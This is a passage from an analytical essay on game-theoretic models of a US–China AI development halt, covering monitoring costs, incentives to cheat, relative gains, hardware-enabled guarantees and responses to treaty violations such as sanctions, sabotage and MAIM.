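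Making compliance more valuable can also extend the halt. Gan considers a treaty that also commits the follower to do as much safety research as the leader. In the simulation, this lowers the risk under a full 36-month halt from 2.3 per cent to 1.6, a cut of about a third. Applying the same proportion to the game's 10 per cent risk gives 6.8 per cent and raises the payoff from compliance to 2.6. This small increase makes cheating less tempting and makes both governments willing to pay more for monitoring. The critical window falls to 5.44 months and the halt lasts until month 25.5.

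The commitment lapses if either state breaks out of the halt, so it makes complying safer without making breakout safer. Inspectors would have to verify the commitment, which would add to the cost of monitoring. The halt would still last longer than the original halt if that cost rose by no more than 27 per cent.

### Rivals that are closer together

The follower in the main example is weak. Without copying, its research would run at 13 per cent of the leader's speed. In this model, it could reach that speed with 1.7 per cent of the leader's computing power. Gan also tries stronger followers that are still six months behind but rely less on diffusion.

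| Speed of the follower's own research, relative to the leader's | Months to catch up at the start | Last workable month |
|---|---|---|
| 13% (main example) | 12.0 | 18.9 |
| 27% | 9.1 | 8.0 |
| 42% | 7.6 | 2.5 |
| 71% | 6.0 | never |
| 100% (equal computing power) | 4.4 | never |

A follower with as much computing power as the leader needs only 4.4 months to catch up. Deterring it takes 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example, which is more than the two states will pay for. They would pay if monitoring cost half as much, because the critical window would then be 3.45 months, less than the 4.4 months the follower needs. Even then, by the paper's formula, the halt would last only about five months.

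China's place in this table depends on how much of its computing power a covert project could use. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72 per cent of the AI computing power installed since 2022 is in the United States and about 10 per cent is in China, so China has about 14 per cent as much as the United States. If China used all of it as effectively as the leader uses its own, it would fall between the second and third rows, and the halt would last between two and a half and eight months. But China could hardly do that in secret. A covert project running on about an eighth of China's chips would match the main example, so if a halt keeps most chips under inspection, China may be closer to the weak follower.

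If the two countries are also equal in capability, any secret progress puts the cheat ahead at once and leaves no time to respond. For this case, Gan assumes instead that a breakout succeeds when it has made a certain amount of progress, measured in months at full speed from the start of the 18-month period. If six months of progress is decisive, the halt can't begin. If 12 months is decisive, the halt lasts until month 12.4, and if all 18 are needed, it lasts until month 22.8. The size of a decisive lead is therefore one of the most important numbers in the model and one of the hardest to know.

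The leader might cheat too. The main example assumes the follower always has 12 months to respond to a breakout by the leader. This is generous, because the leader's computing power also grows during the halt. If a leader's breakout is instead decisive after 12 months of full-speed progress, the follower's time to respond shrinks faster than the leader's, and the halt again lasts only until month 12.4.

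### Unequal stakes

The main example also assumes that each country gets half the control if they race. A country with a head start would probably expect more than half, and that expectation weakens the halt.

If the leader expects 60 per cent of the control and the follower expects 40, the follower's payoff from a race falls. Its payoff from compliance falls too, because Gan assumes that a halt preserves each country's share. A successful breakout would still bring it everything, so the chance of detection needed to deter it rises from 32 per cent to 43. The follower also gains less from the halt and will pay less for the monitoring that would deter it, so the halt ends at month 2.9. With a 55–45 split in the leader's favour, the halt lasts until month 10.8, and with the same split in the follower's favour, until month 25.7.

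A larger lead therefore gives the leader more time to respond, but it probably also gives the follower less reason to keep the agreement. Gan varies these effects separately and doesn't establish which is stronger. If the second is large, a leader that wanted the halt to last might benefit from promising the follower a bigger share of whatever comes after it.

### When a race looks too dangerous to join

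The game assumes that governments put the chance of catastrophe in a race at 40 per cent. In the simulation it is 80 per cent, and if the leader believed that figure, its threat to restart development would no longer be credible. At 40 per cent risk, the control it could recover by restarting is worth 1.2 after allowing for the chance of survival. At 80 per cent it is worth 0.4, less than the 0.6 that restarting adds to development costs. The contest would then be what game theorists call chicken, and the leader would let the follower win. If the follower knew this, no amount of monitoring would deter it.

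Safety research gradually makes the threat to restart credible by making a race easier to survive. In the simulation, the threat becomes credible after 6.1 months of the halt, and both states then accept the agreement until month 10.4. Gan concludes that an agreement can have an opening date as well as a closing one. But this research takes place during the halt, so both states would have to comply for six months with nothing to deter them from cheating. They might do so if they trusted each other or had no covert project ready, but the model doesn't explain why they would. Alternatively, they could do more of the safety research before the halt begins.

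In a version of the scenario where a race carries a much lower risk, 28 per cent, the threat to restart is credible from the first day, but the halt prevents so little harm that governments will pay very little to monitor it. The halt lasts until month 0.1, or month 5.3 if monitoring costs half as much.

Given these results, fear of the technology may not make up for weak detection. Fear lowers the value of a secret lead, as the earlier examples showed, but it also makes the other side reluctant to retaliate by racing. A government that regards a race as nearly suicidal would need another response, such as sabotaging the covert project.

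### How far to trust the numbers

Gan chose the payoffs instead of measuring them, and says that no evidence guides the values assigned to survival and control. Gan also chose the cost of monitoring, and doubling it is enough to prevent the agreement. So month 18.9 isn't an estimate of how long a real halt would last, and whether each change moves the date earlier or later is more informative than the date itself.

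If control is worth 10 instead of 4, the required chance of detection rises to 54 per cent and the halt ends a little before month 12. If it is worth 20, the required chance rises to 62 per cent, yet the halt lasts slightly longer than in the main example, because governments with so much at stake will pay more for monitoring. The required chance never exceeds 70 per cent, however large the prize. In the previous section it approached 100 per cent, because a bigger prize made only cheating more attractive. Here a bigger prize also makes complying more attractive, because a state that complies keeps its half share. That assumption may not convince someone who thinks a halt merely postpones a contest that one side will win outright.

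The paper is a single-author preprint that discloses AI help with the algebra and the code. An earlier preprint, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), discloses that Anthropic's Claude helped derive and check the algebra, write the simulation code and edit the draft. The AI help matters less for the game, because anybody can check its main results with a calculator, and they do follow from the stated payoffs. The catch-up times and simulated risks are harder to check because most of them depend on the code.

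Some of the model's simplifications favour the halt. Every finding of cheating is true and both governments see it, so neither restarts over a false alarm or disputes the evidence. Both also know exactly how good the monitoring is, so a violator never misjudges its chance of being caught. A finding on the last day before the follower catches up is as useful as one on the first day, because restarting fully restores the leader's position either way.

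Other simplifications make the halt look more fragile. The game covers a single round of decisions, whereas real governments could renew an agreement repeatedly and would risk losing future cooperation if they cheated. The only punishment in the model is a restart. If the other side was willing to impose sanctions or carry out sabotage that reduced the violator's payoff by a further 1.5, the required chance of detection would fall from 32 per cent to 19 per cent, and the halt would hold for as long as the model applies.

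The most questionable assumption may be that a follower wins by overtaking a paused leader. In Gan's simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day does overtake, but then it has nobody left to copy and its research becomes very slow. The leader waits out the full 36 months, restarts, and still reaches expert-beating AI first, in month 39.6. The breakout matters only if the follower can do something decisive with its temporary lead, such as a crippling cyberattack. If only reaching expert-beating AI first matters, this follower has no reason to cheat and the leader hardly needs to watch it. The follower would still need to watch the leader, whose breakout could take it to expert-beating AI.

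Even where all the conditions hold, racing remains an equilibrium. A government that expects its rival to cheat does best by cheating too. If it complied, it would either detect the cheating in time and end up in the race anyway, or miss it and lose. Adequate monitoring makes compliance stable when each government expects the other to comply, but it doesn't create that expectation.

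## Theories of relative advantage and who gains from cheating

Gan's game shows what a government would do to get strategic control, given a value for that control. It doesn't explain why a government would want control enough to jeopardize a halt that makes it safer. International relations scholars usually answer that states care about their position relative to their rivals as well as how well off they are.

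### Gains that a rival can use

Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation*, put this concern into a formula. A state that gets V from a deal while its partner gets W values the deal at

U = V − k(W − V)

where k is how much the state minds the gap. Suppose each state gets 4 without a halt, and a halt would give China 6 and the United States 9. If k is 0.5, China values the halt at 4.5 and signs. If k is 1, it values the halt at 3 and refuses, even though its own payoff would have risen by half.

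Under the same formula, a state can prefer to wreck a deal it has already signed. A critic of Plan A, arguing with the AI Futures Project, suggested that China might deliberately trigger the plan's mutual destruction of data centres, because its economy would depend less on AI chips than America's. Suppose both countries start with 6, and the destruction leaves China with 4 and the United States with 1. With k at 1, China values that outcome at 7, compared with 6 before, so it prefers the result even though it is poorer.

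Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, showed that concern about relative gains is a serious obstacle to cooperation mainly when two states face each other alone. Among many states, one that gains less than one partner may gain more than several others, and one that refuses every unequal deal falls behind those that accept them. This finding offers little reassurance about an AI halt, because the United States and China would each be watching mostly the other.

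Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, models states that care only about what they themselves end up with. But a state that gains more from cooperation can later use force against one that gained less. If the losses from fighting are low enough to make force worth using, cooperation breaks down. If they are too high, the same states cooperate and accept unequal gains. So relative gains matter when a state can use its advantage against the one that gained less.

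The incentive to cheat on an AI halt depends heavily on what a lead in AI would let a state do. A state would lose money by falling behind in commercial software, but it could lose its independence if a rival became able to disable its nuclear forces. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) defines a decisive strategic advantage as the ability to get one's way across all levers of power and to keep that ability indefinitely. Patell and Guest are very unsure that AI could provide one, since the leader would have to reduce the expected damage from retaliation to a level it could bear. But they note that governments might fear such an advantage whether or not it is possible.

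### The chance of winning against the risk of disaster

A state that breaks a halt improves its chance of winning a race but also brings back the dangers of racing. Aarne and Petrie (2025) compare this gain with those dangers in a simple model in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. The guarantees, or flexHEGs, are proposed security processors attached to AI chips. They could prove to outsiders what a chip has been doing or block forbidden uses.

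Let the halt be worth 1 to each state and winning the race be worth U. Losing is worth nothing, the same as a catastrophe that ruins both sides. If d is the chance that a race ends in catastrophe and w is the chance that the state which cheats first wins a race that doesn't, the halt is stable when

U × (1 − d) × w < 1

Aarne and Petrie set U at 1.5 and d at 10 per cent. A state with a 60 per cent chance of winning (w) then gets 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.81 from cheating, which is less than 1, so it complies. A state with an 80 per cent chance gets 1.08 and cheats. The break-even point is 74 per cent. Detection affects w. If the rival notices at once and restarts, two equal states return to roughly even odds, but every month of undetected work raises the cheater's chance of winning.

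The 10 per cent risk is based on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, whose median answer gave at least a 5 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. Aarne and Petrie assume that an uncoordinated race would be more dangerous than that. In their example, though, the risk has surprisingly little effect, since the break-even point would still be 67 per cent without it. The halt is stable mostly because winning is worth only 1.5 times as much as the status quo, and few states would risk what they have for a 50 per cent chance of that gain.

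The table gives the chance of winning at which cheating starts to pay.

| Value of winning (halt = 1) | 10% risk of catastrophe | 30% risk | 50% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 74% | 95% | never pays |
| 2 | 56% | 71% | 100% |
| 4 | 28% | 36% | 50% |
| 10 | 11% | 14% | 20% |

A state that cheats first should have at least even odds against an equal rival, so if it needs only a 50 per cent chance of winning or less to make cheating worthwhile, even immediate detection cannot preserve the halt. Aarne and Petrie say that U, the value a state places on winning, would be between 2 and 10 for a state that valued territory and resources in simple proportion. They chose 1.5 as a compromise between that and a state content with what it has. If governments are greedier than this assumes, the halt would be much less stable.

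(The paper also contains a slip. It says that cooperation is stable whatever the first defector's odds once d exceeds 1/U, but the formula gives 1 − 1/U. For a prize worth 4, this raises the required risk from 25 per cent to 75.)

Aarne and Petrie concede that treating defeat as no better than catastrophe is unrealistic, because states would probably rather be conquered by humans than destroyed by AI. If losing is worth 0.4 instead of nothing, the break-even point in the main example falls from 74 per cent to 65 per cent. However, a state that values losing at nothing always has a reason to restart when it catches its rival cheating, unlike the frightened leader in Gan's model.

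### Why an easy exit can help

Aarne and Petrie think an agreement may be more stable if either side can leave it overnight. If the chips only report what they are doing, a state can start cheating at any time, but a rival that notices can start just as quickly, so the first to leave gains little.

The alternative is to build locks that block forbidden work into the chips, under rules that change only when the major states sign an update. A state that secretly found a way round the locks could use its own chips freely while its rival's stayed restricted. It could also refuse to sign the update that would lift those restrictions. A software flaw might unlock a very large number of chips at once. In the main example, cheating would be worth 0.74 under a verification agreement that kept the first defector's chance of winning at 55 per cent, and 1.08 if the locks held the rival back long enough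 to raise that chance to 80 per cent.

Locks are better if a very short breakout could settle the contest before anyone responded. Aarne and Petrie say that if verification were near-instant, a cheater would have to complete the decisive act within perhaps hours, which they find implausible at present. Davidson estimates that a breakout in 2033 would take a couple of weeks, which would leave more time to respond.

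An easy exit is also risky because a verification agreement leaves large amounts of unrestricted computing power in place, and a collapse could start a faster and more dangerous race than the one the halt interrupted. Although this danger would make a collapse worse, in the model it makes the halt more stable, since a higher d makes cheating less attractive. If a collapse carried a 30 per cent risk of catastrophe, the break-even point would rise to 95 per cent.

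### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

When the condition holds, the contest is a stag hunt, in which each state prefers to comply unless the other cheats. The essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* uses nuclear weapons to show how this differs from a prisoner's dilemma. Building them is a prisoner's dilemma, because a state that builds alone can take more from its rival than the weapons cost. Deciding whether to use them is, given a few assumptions, a stag hunt, because under mutual assured destruction neither side wants to launch first if the other won't.

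Analysts disagree about which game describes advanced AI. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) begins with a one-round prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Cooperation gives the highest economic growth, but the dominant equilibrium is for each country to sabotage the other.

The same disagreement arose publicly when the AI Futures Project announced Plan A. One commenter argued that two governments willing to sign such a deal, or to go further and dismantle the chip industry, would be too afraid of AI to want a covert project. If they did dismantle the industry, he thought it over 70 per cent likely that spies would expose a covert project, and he expected bombing to follow. Another replied that each state can always gain power by building AI somewhat stronger than the level that would be best for both. In this view, governments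 that think AI is very dangerous will set a lower limit and then cheat on that one.

To illustrate the reply with made-up numbers, suppose each state values its survival at 100. One step past the agreed limit adds 2 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe for both, and moves an advantage worth 3 from the complying state to the cheat. Together they lose 4, so they were right to set the limit where they did. But the cheat gains 3 and loses only 2. If AI turns out to be more dangerous and the same step adds 10 points of risk, neither state will take it. But if the governments had known this, they would probably have agreed on a lower limit, where the next step again adds about 2 points and cheating is tempting again.

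The weak point in this reasoning is the value of 3 given to the advantage. By Powell's condition, an advantage over a rival is worth having only if the state can use it, and a model slightly stronger than the rules allow seems unlikely to disarm anybody. To get an advantage that could, a state would have to go far past the limit, where fear of the technology matters much more. Cheating could also be discovered, which might end the halt. If the halt is worth 20 more than a race, a 5 per cent chance of ending it is enough to cancel a net gain of 1.

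But a government probably would not end a halt over a small breach, and small breaches are also the hardest to find. So both commenters may be partly right. Fear could deter states from a secret dash for superintelligence but not from a series of minor violations, each too small to be worth a crisis.

The first commenter's side also argued that countries sometimes keep their word even when cheating would benefit them. The reply was that this is a different reason from fear. On this view, states choose the limit based on fear, but whether they stay below it depends on things like honour and transparency.

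Detection matters even if the game is a stag hunt. A state that complies while its rival cheats does worse than if it had already been racing, so it needs some confidence that its rival will comply. In the flexHEG example, a state whose rival would have a 60 per cent chance of winning by cheating first should comply if it thinks the rival is at least 42 per cent likely to comply. If slower detection raises that chance of winning to 70 per cent, the threshold rises to 83 per cent. Neither government has an incentive to cheat on a compliant rival in either case, but in the second, modest suspicion would be enough to start a race.

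### What rivals know about each other

Better information can also make a race more dangerous. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016) modelled teams that can develop powerful AI faster by taking less care. They found that the danger rises as teams learn more about one another's capabilities.

When two teams can see each other's capabilities, the leader is as careful as its lead allows. Safety runs from 0, where disaster is certain, to 1, where it is impossible, and the lead is measured on the same scale. If each team considers defeat as bad as disaster, the leader's safety level equals its lead, so a lead of 0.6 means a 40 per cent chance of disaster and a lead of 0.1 means a 90 per cent chance. If the teams mind defeat only half as much, the leader can be twice as careful.

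If a halt failed after letting the follower catch up, and inspectors had kept both sides well informed about each other, the two rivals would be closely matched and would know it. On this model, their race would be very dangerous. A government that understood this would have more reason to keep the halt, unless it decided that the other side was about to leave.

### A follower that signs to slow the leader

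In the same exchange with its critic, the AI Futures Project said that the side falling behind generally has more reason to want a deal. The critic doubted that China would see itself as falling behind. China was perhaps eight months behind in AI models, but it was ahead in batteries, drones, industrial robots and electricity, and it might not believe that a gap of months could be fatal. The project accepted that this would weaken China's motive, but added that the United States would have more reason to sign if China were catching up.

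A follower might also sign in bad faith. The Plan A scenario gives a covert Chinese project less than a 10 per cent chance of both staying hidden and moving fast enough to win, and concludes that it wouldn't be worth attempting. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog objected that slowing America could be a goal in itself, so China would come out ahead by signing and cheating even if the covert project failed.

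Signing the deal and cheating on it are separate decisions, and the objection conflates them. American development slows if China signs, whether or not China then cheats, so the slowdown is a reason to sign but not a further reason to cheat. A covert project has to offer China enough additional benefit to justify the risk of losing that slowdown. Suppose the deal is worth 6 to China, a race 2 and a successful covert project 10. If the project succeeds one time in ten and America catches it the other nine, which restarts the race, cheating is worth 2.8 on average and China is better off complying.

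The reader still has a point, because a low chance of success isn't enough to deter cheating. If the nine failures stay secret, China keeps the deal each time and cheating is worth 6.4, slightly more than complying. In this example, it takes a 10 per cent chance of discovery to remove the incentive, ignoring the cost of the project. If nobody would ever find the project, a government loses only money when it fails, and governments have often funded projects with little hope of success.

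The usual reply, that a small project couldn't catch up, depends on the open projects continuing to advance. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with Kokotajlo, a covert project on smuggled chips could not keep pace with the open ones, but under Plan A the open ones keep advancing. Under a stricter halt, legal AI would stop improving, and a covert project would only have to reach a fixed level of capability to catch up.

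In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's Plan A, Kokotajlo acknowledged that 100,000 hidden chips might confer an advantage in a world that had dismantled its chip factories, though he thought they would confer little under Plan A. A secret project with those chips might make its algorithms ten or a hundred times more efficient in a decade, and be a few years from automating AI research while negotiators were still arguing. The commenter who wanted to dismantle the factories answered that the winner would then have little for its AI to use. Under Plan A it could take over huge data centres, a robot workforce and drones, but without them it would have to build everything from scratch, and others would notice. So a stricter halt makes it easier for a small project to get ahead but harder for it to use its lead against others.

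### A leader with more to lose

The state leading the AI race has more reason to refuse a halt and is better able to break one. In the flexHEG example, a state with an 80 per cent chance of winning the race expects a payoff of 1.08 from racing, so it won't sign an equal agreement worth 1. It would sign if it thought the risk of catastrophe was above 17 per cent.

The follower could also offer concessions, as Aarne and Petrie suggest. With a 20 per cent chance of winning, the follower expects only 0.27 from a race. If the two could divide the halt's combined value of 2 freely, any division that gave the leader more than 1.08 and the follower more than 0.27 would leave both better off than racing. That range is wide, but the agreed shares would still have to be large enough to stop either from cheating first.

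Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that real concessions are hard to agree on because the terms likely to attract Beijing are those most likely to repel Washington. Plan A offers China access to algorithms, time for its companies to catch up and an eventual place near the frontier. A deal that kept a decisive American advantage would look to Beijing like "technologically enforced containment". Friedman thinks better verification can't fix this because the disagreement is over who benefits.

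Aarne and Petrie describe a similar conflict over what the leader might promise. A follower would want a guaranteed balance of power, for example through shared models or by letting each bloc switch off much of the other's AI hardware. A leader would much rather keep its technology and promise not to threaten anybody's sovereignty. The follower has reason to hold out for the stronger guarantee early, while it still has military and economic power to bargain with. If it accepts the promise and the leader later invents an unforeseen weapon, the follower will be too weak to renegotiate.

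### Can a leader promise restraint?

Patell and Guest examine whether such a promise could be believed. They are concerned that a rival might attack the United States to stop it from gaining a decisive advantage, so they look for ways Washington could show that it would not use that advantage to destroy another state's independence.

Spending money to show good faith doesn't work, because an aggressive government would spend it too, having even more to gain from keeping its rivals calm until it is strong enough to dominate them. A public promise works only if a government would lose more by breaking it than it would gain from dominance. An aggressive government that values dominance at 30 and its reputation at 5 would gain by breaking its promise, and a state that no longer depends on the international system may value its reputation even less. Governments also change, so a rival might trust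 one president but have no idea who will hold office when the advantage arrives.

Patell and Guest's more speculative proposals add a penalty for breaking the promise. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country that it doesn't control and use them remotely, on the understanding that the host would seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. Plan A's Mongolian data centres would put American chips at risk in much the same way. But AI might make the United States so rich that it could afford to lose the chips, or so strong that it could take them back.

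The United States could instead try to make domination impossible by building AI systems that reliably refuse to help with it. Rivals would then have to verify that the known systems behaved as promised and that there were no secret ones. Ruling out secret systems might mean tracking large amounts of computing power across the country, which is much of what a halt would require.

Patell and Guest doubt that these measures would be enough if a rival is certain that the United States both will gain a decisive advantage and wants to use it. Real governments will be less sure. A rival that doubts whether such an advantage is possible, or expects to catch up within a few years, needs only enough reassurance to make an attack look like the worse option.

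Restraint could also help a halt, but a one-sided promise of restraint might harm it. Suppose the leader's promise raises the value to the follower of losing the race from 0 to 0.8. In the flexHEG example, the follower's break-even chance of winning then falls from 74 per cent to 44 per cent, because it has much less to lose by racing. If both states make the promise, and winning is worth only 1.2 to either, the break-even chance rises to 78 per cent. Patell and Guest deal mainly with what the United States could do alone, and leave promises by several countries to future research.

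## Strategic analyses of retaliation after a violation

In January 1961, American arguments about a nuclear test ban were mostly about whether anyone could detect a secret Soviet explosion. Fred Iklé, who had studied treaty violations for the RAND Corporation and later headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, thought these arguments neglected what would happen after detection. In his *Foreign Affairs* article "After Detection—What?", he argued that a government tempted to cheat also considers how others would respond if it were caught. If it expects to be better off even after that response, good inspectors won't stop it from cheating.

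### Iklé's argument

*Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001) presents Iklé's argument that a government may cheat even if inspections catch almost every violation, as long as it thinks it can "discourage, circumvent, or absorb" the reaction. For example, it might threaten war, win over countries whose help is needed to enforce sanctions, or endure the penalties. Treaty designers therefore have to study how a violator could escape punishment as well as detection.

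*The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (Iklé, 1960) divides the possible consequences of a violation into four: world opinion, the injured country's political reaction, military measures that restore the situation that would have existed without a treaty, and measures that go further.

He expected little of world opinion, because "memory is so short". He thought sanctions would worry a cautious government more than an adventurous one, and doubted they would work without military measures behind them. International organisations might help keep up the will to punish, but a violator could also exploit their weaknesses.

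Restoring the old situation would mean resuming tests after a test ban is violated, or resuming development after an AI halt is violated. Iklé thought this a weak deterrent because a violator gains a lead if it succeeds and is no worse off than before the treaty if it fails.

That is only true of a government that sees little benefit in the treaty. In the earlier example, compliance was worth 6 and a secret lead 10. If having no treaty is worth 5.5, the threat of ending the treaty deters cheating only when the chance of discovery is at least 89 per cent. If having no treaty is worth 2, the threshold falls to 50 per cent. In Gan's model, a restart is the only punishment, and it still deters cheating because both states much prefer the halt to a race. A government that signed a halt without much fear of AI would be closer to the cheat Iklé had in mind.

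Iklé put more faith in measures that would leave the violator worse off than if there had never been a treaty. A violation clears up doubts about a state's intentions, so the injured country might give up on negotiated restraint and spend heavily on its forces, turning the violator's short-term gain into a long-term loss. But this requires the injured country to make what Iklé called a "double sacrifice" by paying more for defence and risking a sharper arms race. Potential violators have to see beforehand that it is willing to do both, and Iklé doubted that they would.

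### Why the injured state might hold back

A government injured by a violation usually has other business with the violator. Iklé expected it to hesitate before risking long-term policies that looked more promising than countering "an accomplished evasion". The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank that is sceptical of arms control, claims that the US government typically avoids acting on violations in order to protect the arms control process. An AI halt would add to this temptation, because a government that thinks the halt is preventing a catastrophe would have to put it at risk to punish a breach.

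A government could also decide that the evidence isn't good enough. Iklé wanted evidence that the public would accept as authoritative and impartial. By 2001, according to Roberts, many American allies thought the United States unreliable at uncovering and sharing evidence of violations. He added that they must also find it more convenient to argue about the evidence than to help punish a violator. A government can give its own public the same excuse. It can ask for another inspection, or quietly improve its defences and live with the breach, and either may be reasonable when the violation is small.

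A state considering a violation can anticipate how others will respond. *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (Koch, Scheber and Guthe, 2018) examined four long-running violations and concluded that differences in stakes and resolve may matter more than anything else. In three of the four, the violator generally cared far more about cheating than the other side cared about stopping it. In the fourth, the Soviet Union built a large illegal radar even though it was likely to be detected, because it expected a response it could accept. Koch and colleagues concede that their sample is skewed because it includes only violations, so it can't show how often the fear of a response prevents one.

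The violator and the government trying to stop it might have more equal stakes in an AI halt. A government that believed a covert project could end its independence, or kill everyone, would care about stopping it at least as much as the violator cared about finishing it. This is less true of a training run slightly over the limit.

### What a government could do

The responses proposed for AI differ in how soon they would work and how much they would burden the state using them. The entries below are rough judgements.

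| Response | Time to take effect | Cost to the punisher | Risk of escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resuming development | Months | Loses the halt | Starts a race |
| Trade sanctions | Months to years | Lost trade | Fairly low |
| Cutting off chips | Years, if the violator has a stockpile | Lost sales | Fairly low |
| Covert sabotage | Days to months | Low unless traced | Moderate |
| Military strikes | Hours to days | Possibly war | Very high |
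| Destruction arranged in advance | Days | May lose its own data centres | High |

A strict halt would make it slower for a government to respond to a violation by resuming development, which looks like the easiest response because it needs nobody's permission. The MIRI Technical Governance Team, the group behind the MIRI draft treaty, describes a world in which a company such as OpenAI would sell products based on existing AI, while Chinese and American auditors inside the company checked that it was doing nothing more ambitious. After ten years, many of the people who knew how to build frontier models would be doing other work. Plan A would keep the research going, so both a violator and the other members could restart much faster.

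Cutting off a violator's chip supply is an attractive option because so few companies can make the chips. TSMC in Taiwan makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the lithography machines needed to produce them. But a cut-off mainly affects chips the violator doesn't have yet. It would hamper a decade-long covert project, because old chips wear out, but would have almost no effect on one that took two weeks.

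American companies and American allies hold most of the critical positions in the chip supply chain, so the United States can threaten China with a cut-off much more easily than China can threaten the United States. The American threat is weaker if the United States is already withholding its best chips, and it will weaken further as China builds its own supply chain. China would need another way to deter the United States, probably sabotage, force or an arrangement agreed in advance.

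### MIRI's enforcement ladder

The MIRI draft provides for "protective actions". The MIRI Technical Governance Team describes these as escalating from sanctions to cyber operations that interrupt a project, and then to seizing or disabling its hardware. In extreme cases, members could destroy the hardware, the models and the rest of the programme, while trying to limit other harm. The actions apply to any state credibly moving towards superintelligence, whether or not it has signed the agreement.

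A member can't escape these protective actions by leaving. It would have to spend 12 months helping to neutralise its chip clusters and other relevant assets, and would face the same actions afterwards if it raced for superintelligence. Aarne and Petrie, by contrast, favour an easy exit. States that join are rewarded with access to the coalition's computing clusters for socially beneficial work, and poorer ones also get technical help and pay less of the cost.

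The team calls its approach to inspection "verification at gunpoint". A coalition of frightened governments would demand that another state let its AI infrastructure be monitored. They would warn that if the state refused, they would do almost anything to stop it from building superintelligence, including destroying that infrastructure, even if the state treated this as grounds for military retaliation. If gentle inspection methods didn't give them enough confidence, they would insist on more intrusive ones.

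This shifts the burden of proof to the suspect, which has to convince the coalition that it hasn't committed a violation. Iklé's injured state had to convince itself and its allies that one had taken place. The shift makes it harder for a suspect to stall by arguing about a satellite photograph, but it also makes refusing inspection much more dangerous for a state that hasn't cheated. A state in the position of Iraq, which obstructed inspectors after suspending its weapons programmes, would face destruction for something it hadn't done.

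Leaders would accept the risks of force, the team argues, if they believed that superintelligence would probably kill everybody. Suppose a government values its survival at 100 and thinks a rival's covert project has a 30 per cent chance of destroying it. A strike that would stop the project four times in five is then worth 24. If the strike has a 10 per cent chance of starting a war that would cost the government 80, that is an expected cost of 8, and the government strikes. If it puts the danger of the project at 5 per cent, the strike saves only 4 and it holds back. (The sum leaves out what the government would lose if the project succeeded and the rival kept control of its AI.)

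So fear of AI makes the threat of force more credible, whereas in Gan's model it made the threat to restart development less credible. A government too afraid of AI to resume development could still be willing to bomb a violator.

The team's own precedents for how the world can deal with states that pursue dangerous technology are less encouraging. It cites the sanctions on North Korea, which got nuclear weapons anyway, and the repeated sabotage of Iran's nuclear programme. North Korea and Iran are also much weaker than the United States or China, which have nuclear weapons and could each veto a formal finding against themselves under the draft. A coalition led by the United States and China could enforce the agreement against almost anybody else. If one of the two cheated, the coalition would be divided and the other would be enforcing the agreement against a nuclear power.

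Escalating gradually also takes time. Sanctions make sense as a first step against a country that is starting to collect chips. But if a government has seized its declared data centres and needs only a fortnight to achieve its aim, its rival would have to go straight to disabling hardware, which is the step most likely to start a war.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that states will sabotage one another's most threatening AI projects with or without a treaty. It calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time.

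Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state racing to dominate its rivals through AI should expect them to disable its project before it finishes, which makes the project a poor bet. The rivals would be in danger if the state lost control of its AI and at its mercy if it kept control, so they have reason to stop it either way. Hendrycks and colleagues say the AI superpowers are already in this position and only need to recognise it.

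A state trying to stop a rival would begin with spying. It could then move to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks and physical attacks on data centres or power plants, and finally to threats against things unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks are probably unnecessary. They also think a state couldn't protect a large project for long, because data centres above ground can't be defended against hypersonic missiles. Building them underground would take three to five times as long and push the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and rivals could sabotage the site during construction.

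This is partly an alternative to a halt. Hendrycks and colleagues dismiss a voluntary moratorium because armed forces want the capabilities that would trigger it. They say that an unverified treaty would be ineffective, and that states will break treaties not backed by the threat of force. But they also want each side to use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections from the other, so that neither has to rely on spies. A standoff with clear limits, inspections and a threat of attack against violators would closely resemble the MIRI draft.

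In the terms used earlier, sabotage is mainly deterrence by denial. MIRI's team quotes a colleague's essay, *Refining MAIM*, which defines deterrence as imposing costs on an action to make it less attractive. Suppose a rival finds and wrecks a covert project but otherwise leaves the halt in place. If compliance is worth 6 and the violator loses 1 on the wasted project, it ends up with 5. If a secret lead is worth 10, the rival would need an 80 per cent chance of finding and stopping the project in time to deter the violation. If the lead is worth 30, it would need a 96 per cent chance. Unless a further penalty follows, sabotage has to be very reliable to deter violations, because the violator loses so little if the project is wrecked.

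### The objections to MAIM

Under nuclear deterrence, a government can wait until it is attacked to decide whether to retaliate. MAIM requires a government to attack first, in peacetime, because of what it thinks a rival's computers will be able to do later. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It didn't do so, and China tested a bomb in 1964. The United States was far stronger than China at the time, so its restraint is some evidence that governments tolerate threatening projects more readily than MAIM assumes.

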